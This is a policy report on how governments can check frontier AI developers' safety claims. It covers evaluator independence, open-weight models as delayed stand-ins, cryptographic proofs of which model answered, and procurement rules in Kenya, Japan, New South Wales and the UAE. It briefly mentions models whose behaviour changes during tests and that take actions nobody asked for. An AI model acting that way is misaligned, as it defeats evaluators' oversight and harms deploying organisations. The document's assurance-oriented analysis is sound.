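*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit should give its readers. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. No published evaluation of a frontier developer comes close to the highest level. METR could question Anthropic's data and reasoning, but it mostly worked with data Anthropic supplied.

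AEF-1, a standard from an association of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the characteristic they are testing. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must also publish a policy on conflicts of interest and disclose any relevant conflicts alongside their results.

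These conditions miss some conflicts of interest. AEF-1's question about evaluation staff covers only those who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that this misses people who have just left a company or expect to join it. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. In its disclosures for the Anthropic assessment, METR mentioned an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was still "no".

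An assessor's ties to a competitor can also matter. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would assess it from the inside. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes evaluators captured by the industry look independent. The cases show that the standard allows real conflicts of interest, but not that a conflict changed a result, and METR's main findings were unwelcome to the company that had given it access. Future access may be the bigger worry, because an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be given access again, and no disclosure form can record a criticism the evaluator chose to soften.

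Funding disclosures still help a foreign reader judge an evaluator's independence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit evaluator got 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from donations by OpenAI employees. It took no money from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations. An official can read Transluce's work on Claude with those donations in mind, and give more weight to a finding if an evaluator with different donors has also reached it.

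### Open-weight models as a delayed substitute

A government that cannot inspect the newest closed model may be able to inspect an open one of similar ability some months later. AISI has estimated that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September 2026, so by that estimate an open model with similar cyber capability should appear between early January and early April 2027.

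AISI's results fit the four-month estimate fairly well. In July 2026 Kimi K3 got about as far through AISI's simulated corporate network as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier. The two tests may have differed, however. Kimi K3 also completed the full attack once, only 14 weeks after AISI reported the first complete attack by any model. A cyber agency should therefore treat four months as a planning assumption, not a guarantee.

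With an open model's weights on its own machines, the agency can do what no API account allows: remove the model's refusals, run it for as long as it likes, and have it attack a copy of a hospital's network without sending the hospital's data abroad. If the model breaks in, the agency has confirmed that its own systems face the kind of danger a developer's card described months before. If it fails, the agency has learned less, because the closed model may be better and the agency's testers may have used the open one badly.

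The agency can also use the open model to examine the tests. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it scored poorly on a biology test. An analyst can run a published test of the same kind on the open model, fine-tune the model a little, and see how much the score changes. If a little fine-tuning raises the score a lot, the developer's low score is weak evidence of safety unless the developer did similar training.

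But an open model is a poor guide to how a closed model will behave. A test in which Kimi K3 attacks a network does not show whether Claude or GPT would, because each company trains its models to behave differently. The estimated delay of four to seven months also applies only to cyber capability, and the delay for biology could be longer or shorter. The hardware needed to run a model of Kimi K3's size is also expensive, but a government that cannot host one could share the cost with its neighbours or pay a university abroad to run the tests.

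### Proving which model took the test

If AISI tests a model and publishes a good result, a customer in Nairobi who later queries the developer's API cannot tell whether the same model is answering. The developer might have updated the model, or a reseller might have substituted a cheaper one. The answers alone are unreliable evidence, because a different model can also write competent replies.

One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed software on data the machine's owner cannot read and produces a signed record of what it ran. A developer could load its weights into the enclave and a government could load its test questions. The government would get the scores without either side seeing what the other had loaded. Both would have to trust the company that made the processor. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties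 to be online at once, and that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

The other approach relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights that does not reveal them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check this proof, which is called zero-knowledge because it reveals nothing about the weights. If AISI's report and the developer's API used the same fingerprint, the customer in Nairobi would know that the model answering them was the one AISI had tested.

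In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a working prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses from consumer products to checking compliance with future limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

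At those speeds, proving the health ministry's 600 answers would take the supplier about an hour and a half if each request had 1,024 tokens. The ministry would download 11 gigabytes of proofs and check them on an ordinary computer in three and a half hours. That is already practical for a one-off test, but not for everyday service, because proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it. The method is also too slow for the longest cyber tests. At 110 tokens a second, a single attempt at AISI's simulated network that used the full limit of 100 million tokens would take more than ten days to prove, and proving would probably be slower for a frontier model than for Maverick.

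The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all match, so experts still have to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect proof would establish only that a certain model gave certain answers, not that the questions were sensible or the grading fair. A developer could also run a test ten times and publish proofs for the best run. To prevent this, an outsider could choose the questions after the developer had published the model's fingerprint, and require a proof for every answer. The proof might not cover a product's filters, since these are often separate systems. The developer would also have to agree to provide proofs, which a large customer could make a condition of its contract once the technology is ready.

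### What each method can check

| Method | What a government needs | Claims it can check | Claims it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing documents | An analyst and dated copies | Whether a summary matches its tables; whether a test has disappeared; whether outsiders got similar results | Whether the figures are right; what the developer left out |
| Testing through an API | An account, local questions and graders | How often the released product fails in ordinary use; whether a published rate holds in another language | Very rare failures; behaviour that changes during tests; maximum abilities; restricted models |
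| Reading an evaluator with deep access, such as METR | Trust in the evaluator and knowledge of its funding | Whether private evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Anything that rests on redacted evidence, except by trusting the evaluator |
| Reading a public tracker, such as Gray Swan's | Knowledge of who pays for the tests | Large differences between released products on the same test | Small differences; the quality of private questions; behaviour in other settings |
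| Testing a comparable open-weight model | Hardware, skilled staff and some months' patience | Whether a kind of attack works on the government's own systems; whether a test is easy to distort | The closed model's safeguards and behaviour; any claim that must be settled by release day |
| Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs | The developer's cooperation and more mature tools | Whether a stated model gave the stated answers | Whether the test was any good; whether the model is safe |

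## Which national decisions can this evidence support?

A government can reasonably act on a claim it cannot check if acting has only minor downsides and waiting could do serious harm. The same claim may be far too weak to justify using a model in hospitals or blocking it.

### Warning network operators

Suppose a cyber agency is thinking of warning 200 hospitals about a new model, and each hospital would spend ten hours on extra patching. The warning would cost 2,000 working hours. Suppose also that a wave of attacks would cost the hospitals 100,000 hours, and that the patching would prevent a fifth of the damage. If *p* is the probability of the attacks, the warning saves 20,000*p* hours on average. It is worth sending when

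20,000*p* > 2,000, or *p* > 0.1.

These figures are invented, but they show why an agency can act on weak evidence. It only has to think the attacks more than 10 per cent likely. A developer's announcement can be enough for that, even allowing for the publicity a company gets from saying its model is dangerous. Staying silent because nobody had confirmed the claim would be a worse mistake than acting on it and being wrong.

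The threshold rises with the effort the agency asks of hospitals. If each hospital had to spend 50 hours for the same benefit, the warning would be worth sending only if *p* were above 0.5. The agency might then wait a few days for an independent test, such as AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview.

### Approving a model for hospitals

The main risk for a hospital is approving a product with a dangerous failure that nobody tested for. The hospital needs test results for the version it will run, in the language its staff use and on the task they will give it. A system card can help it choose which products to test, but it has to base its final decision on evidence from its own setting.

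Simula's Norwegian tests show how much a published card can leave unanswered. Under sustained pressure from a simulated user, even the strongest open-weight model failed critically in about one in five responses. In the hardest medical cases, where the user confidently asserted something false, 85 to 92 per cent of responses were critical failures.

Simula also tested 15 Norwegian models called Borealis, which the National Library of Norway had built from Google's Gemma 3. They scored up to 22.8 points higher than Gemma 3 on Norwegian health scenarios, on a scale of 0 to 100. But the two largest were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse at resisting a user who insisted on something false. Nobody could have predicted either change from the documentation for Gemma 3. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 don't break down their safety results by language, so a Norwegian hospital could not use them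 to find out how safe those models are in Norwegian.

These results don't give the failure rate of a finished hospital product. Simula tested the models without the extra safeguards that most suppliers add, and scored them relative to one another, not against a fixed safety standard. A hospital can run the same open-source test on its own system without sending data outside the building.

Models that ranked higher on standard benchmarks tended to do worse on safety in Simula's *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment*. The study covers five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, in 36 scenarios on topics such as healthcare and public services. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a hospital should be wary of choosing a model by benchmark rank alone.

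### Blocking a model

A government that blocks a model may have to defend the decision in court. Legal tests vary by country, but the government will probably have to show that the model causes harm and that a milder measure would not prevent it.

A system card can partly support a decision to block a model, because a company can hardly dispute unfavourable figures it published itself. But a finding that a model can break into well-protected systems usually describes the model without its safeguards. The developer will reply that the public gets a filtered product, and it can say the same about AISI's cyber results. Records of actual harm are stronger evidence. When Malaysia blocked Grok, it could point to images that users had already made and to the companies' written answers.

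The disadvantage is that a government has to wait for someone to get hurt. Schwab and colleagues make the same point about rules that prohibit uses of AI rather than its capabilities.

A government can more easily restrict its own staff. Japan's February 2025 alert to officials about DeepSeek concerned the law that would apply to data on foreign servers and did not assess the model's technical merits (Hamamoto, 2026, *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*). Japanese officials must now consult the National Cyber Office before using such services for work, even free ones.

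### A health ministry with 30 days

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. Suppose Kenya's health ministry had 30 days, until Friday 2 October, to decide whether its staff could use the model. Staff want it to draft letters, answer nurses' clinical questions in English and Kiswahili, and update patient records.

| Question | Best source by the deadline | Date in 2026 | Independence | Still unknown |
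|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are its clinical answers right? | Astra system card: 64.7 on HealthBench Professional | 3 September; health scores corrected 22 September | OpenAI's own test | How often its advice is dangerous in Kenyan clinics |
| Does it work in Kiswahili? | International AI Safety Report | 3 February | Independent writers, older models | Astra's results in Kiswahili |
| Does it give in when a nurse insists on something false? | Simula's Norwegian tests | August | Research institute, other models | Whether Astra gives in |
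| Might it take actions nobody asked for? | Astra system card; AISI's simulations | September | OpenAI's own test; a government institute that depends on OpenAI for early access | Its behaviour in the ministry's record system |
| What happens to patient data? | Contract and privacy terms | On request | The supplier's own promises | Where OpenAI's monitoring inspects the data, and for how long it keeps them |
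| Could the ministry suddenly lose access? | Anthropic's notice of its June shutdown, as a precedent | 12 June | Another developer's account | How much notice the ministry would get |

The card's long sections on weapons and cyberattacks hardly matter for a nurse looking up a dose, because they cover deliberate misuse.

The ministry can approve Astra for drafting letters and summarising public documents. The published evidence is good enough for these uses because staff can read the whole draft and correct it before anyone else relies on it. They should leave out patient details until the supplier has answered the questions about data.

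The ministry needs its own test for clinical questions. It could put 600 typical questions to Astra in Kiswahili and have two nurses judge every answer. At three minutes an answer, each nurse would need 30 hours, which fits within the deadline.

Suppose the nurses find no dangerous answers. By the calculation for clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent. If 20,000 staff nationwide each asked ten questions a day, they would get 4 million answers in a month of 20 working days, and up to 20,000 could be dangerous. In a trial with 50 staff, the same rate would produce about 50 dangerous answers in 10,000. If staff checked the answers against treatment guidelines and caught nine in ten of the dangerous ones, about five would get through in the trial and 2,000 nationally. The clean test therefore supports a limited trial but not full approval.

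If the nurses instead found 30 dangerous answers in 600, the ministry should refuse clinical use. At that rate, even the small trial would produce about 500 dangerous answers in a month. The ministry should also refuse to let Astra update patient records for now, whatever the nurses find. Their test covers Astra's answers but not its actions, and the ministry could not learn from a good score who else can read the records.

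Before fully approving Astra for clinical questions, the ministry should use the trial to compare nurses who have it with nurses who don't. A tool that sometimes gives dangerous advice could still reduce mistakes if nurses otherwise rely on memory or an outdated handbook. The ministry would also need to retest the model after major updates and maintain a way for staff to report errors.

### What a state can demand as a buyer

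Only the supplier can answer several of the remaining questions. Japan's Digital Agency has published detailed rules on what officials should ask before they buy. *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) took effect on 1 September and binds national ministries, except for systems that handle secret or security-sensitive information.

The Japanese guideline requires an official planning a purchase to obtain information about the model, the system's design and its main performance measures. The official should also try, within reason, to find out how the developer trained the model and on what data. A procurement checklist adds 33 requirements, 20 of which apply to suppliers in principle, whatever the system's use. For example, suppliers must be able to state the exact version of the model and reduce the risks of major updates.

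Neither the main text nor the 33 requirements mentions system cards. A ministry may ask for test results, such as benchmark scores, but the checklist lists them only as examples of supporting evidence. One suggested measure is for the supplier to tell users what it changed in an update and why, but the suggestions are optional, and this one sets no period of advance notice.

When a model gets a major update, the officials who run the system must check its quality, bias and security before passing it on to users. They can do this only if they learn of the update in time and the old version keeps working while they test the new one. A ministry that borrows the Japanese checklist should therefore write both conditions into the contract. Kenya would also need to change the item on fit with the local language and culture, which only earns bidders extra points in Japan.

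Buyers sometimes require model updates that make their evidence out of date. Yamagata Prefecture's *仕様書* (2026), the specification for a one-year AI service, requires models at least as recent as GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start. The supplier must add newer models during the year. This keeps the prefecture from paying for an obsolete product, but a test from April may be weak evidence about the model its staff are using the following March.

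A buyer may find it harder to get a promise about results. Hamamoto quotes a note in Japan's contract checklist that guaranteeing, for example, "accuracy of at least X" can be difficult because performance depends partly on the underlying model. The note suggests contracting for technical help to improve quality instead. The checklist also covers a supplier's commitment to provide data and cooperate with audits after an incident. A Kenyan buyer could ask for these terms even if the supplier refused to guarantee an error rate.

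Japan also sends difficult cases to specialists. Officials rate a project by how serious a mistake would be, who will use the system and whether staff will judge its output. Ministries must report projects that are probably high-risk to an advisory board that includes a representative of Japan's AI Safety Institute. These would include many clinical uses. The board can advise on a project without testing the model itself.

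New South Wales, an Australian state, puts more of the work on the agency that wants the system. Agencies that deploy AI must complete a self-assessment, which determines whether they treat the project as low, medium or high risk, according to Digital NSW. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that a new spreadsheet tool sets the level of oversight automatically. The highest-risk systems get independent oversight, according to Apolitical. Without it, an agency that is keen to buy a product might understate its risk.

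### What a supervisor can demand

On 23 February 2026, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates announced a guidance note on AI for the financial institutions it supervises (CBUAE, 2026). The law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) says the note is not legally binding but indicates what supervisors will expect.

According to Plenitude Consulting, banks are expected to investigate an outside supplier before using its AI, keep the right to audit the supplier and monitor what it changes. They must hold the supplier's AI to the same standards as their own. Gulf News' *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank* adds that banks remain responsible for AI they get from others, so a bank that accepts a system card without further questions takes on the risk itself.

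The Emirati note is addressed to banks and the New South Wales framework to agencies, so neither directly binds AI developers. A bank or agency has to get system cards, test results and notice of updates through its own contract. A small bank may struggle to get audit rights from OpenAI or Google. If it can't, the supervisor can still limit what the bank does with the model, for example by requiring a person to decide every loan application.

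### Do documents create false assurance?

An official can read a system card in a day or two, while waiting for better evidence can lose the ministry much more working time. If Astra saved each of its 20,000 staff 15 minutes a day, 100,000 working hours would be lost for every month of delay. Some staff might also use personal accounts in the meantime, with no agreed terms for patient data. But the ministry would have to measure the time saved before counting it, since even experienced programmers have misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

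In *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, tairc makes the opposing argument that a long document can make officials feel they have checked a product when they haven't. An agency can receive hundreds of pages, including a model card and benchmark scores, and still not know which configuration produced the results or what happens when the provider changes the model.

An alarming system card can be much stronger evidence than a reassuring one. Suppose that 70 of every 100 models a ministry might buy are safe enough for its purpose, and that 95 per cent of the safe models have a reassuring card, but so do 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, because developers present their best results first. A reassuring card then raises the probability that a model is safe from 70 to only about 73 per cent, while an alarming card lowers it to about 37 per cent.

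These numbers are also invented, but the imbalance is realistic wherever developers can easily produce a good card for an unsafe model. This is why a card can be enough to justify a warning but adds little support for an approval. A reassuring card would be stronger evidence if unsafe models rarely received one, for instance because an outside tester had chosen the questions and published every result.

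Relying on documents is therefore reasonable when a problem they report is the reason for the decision, or when staff can see and undo the model's mistakes. The false-assurance argument is stronger when approval depends on there being no failure of a kind that the developer may never have looked for and users can't easily spot. An education ministry could let teachers use a model to draft lesson plans on the basis of a good system card. For a chatbot that talks to distressed children, the ministry would need tests of that product in the children's own language.
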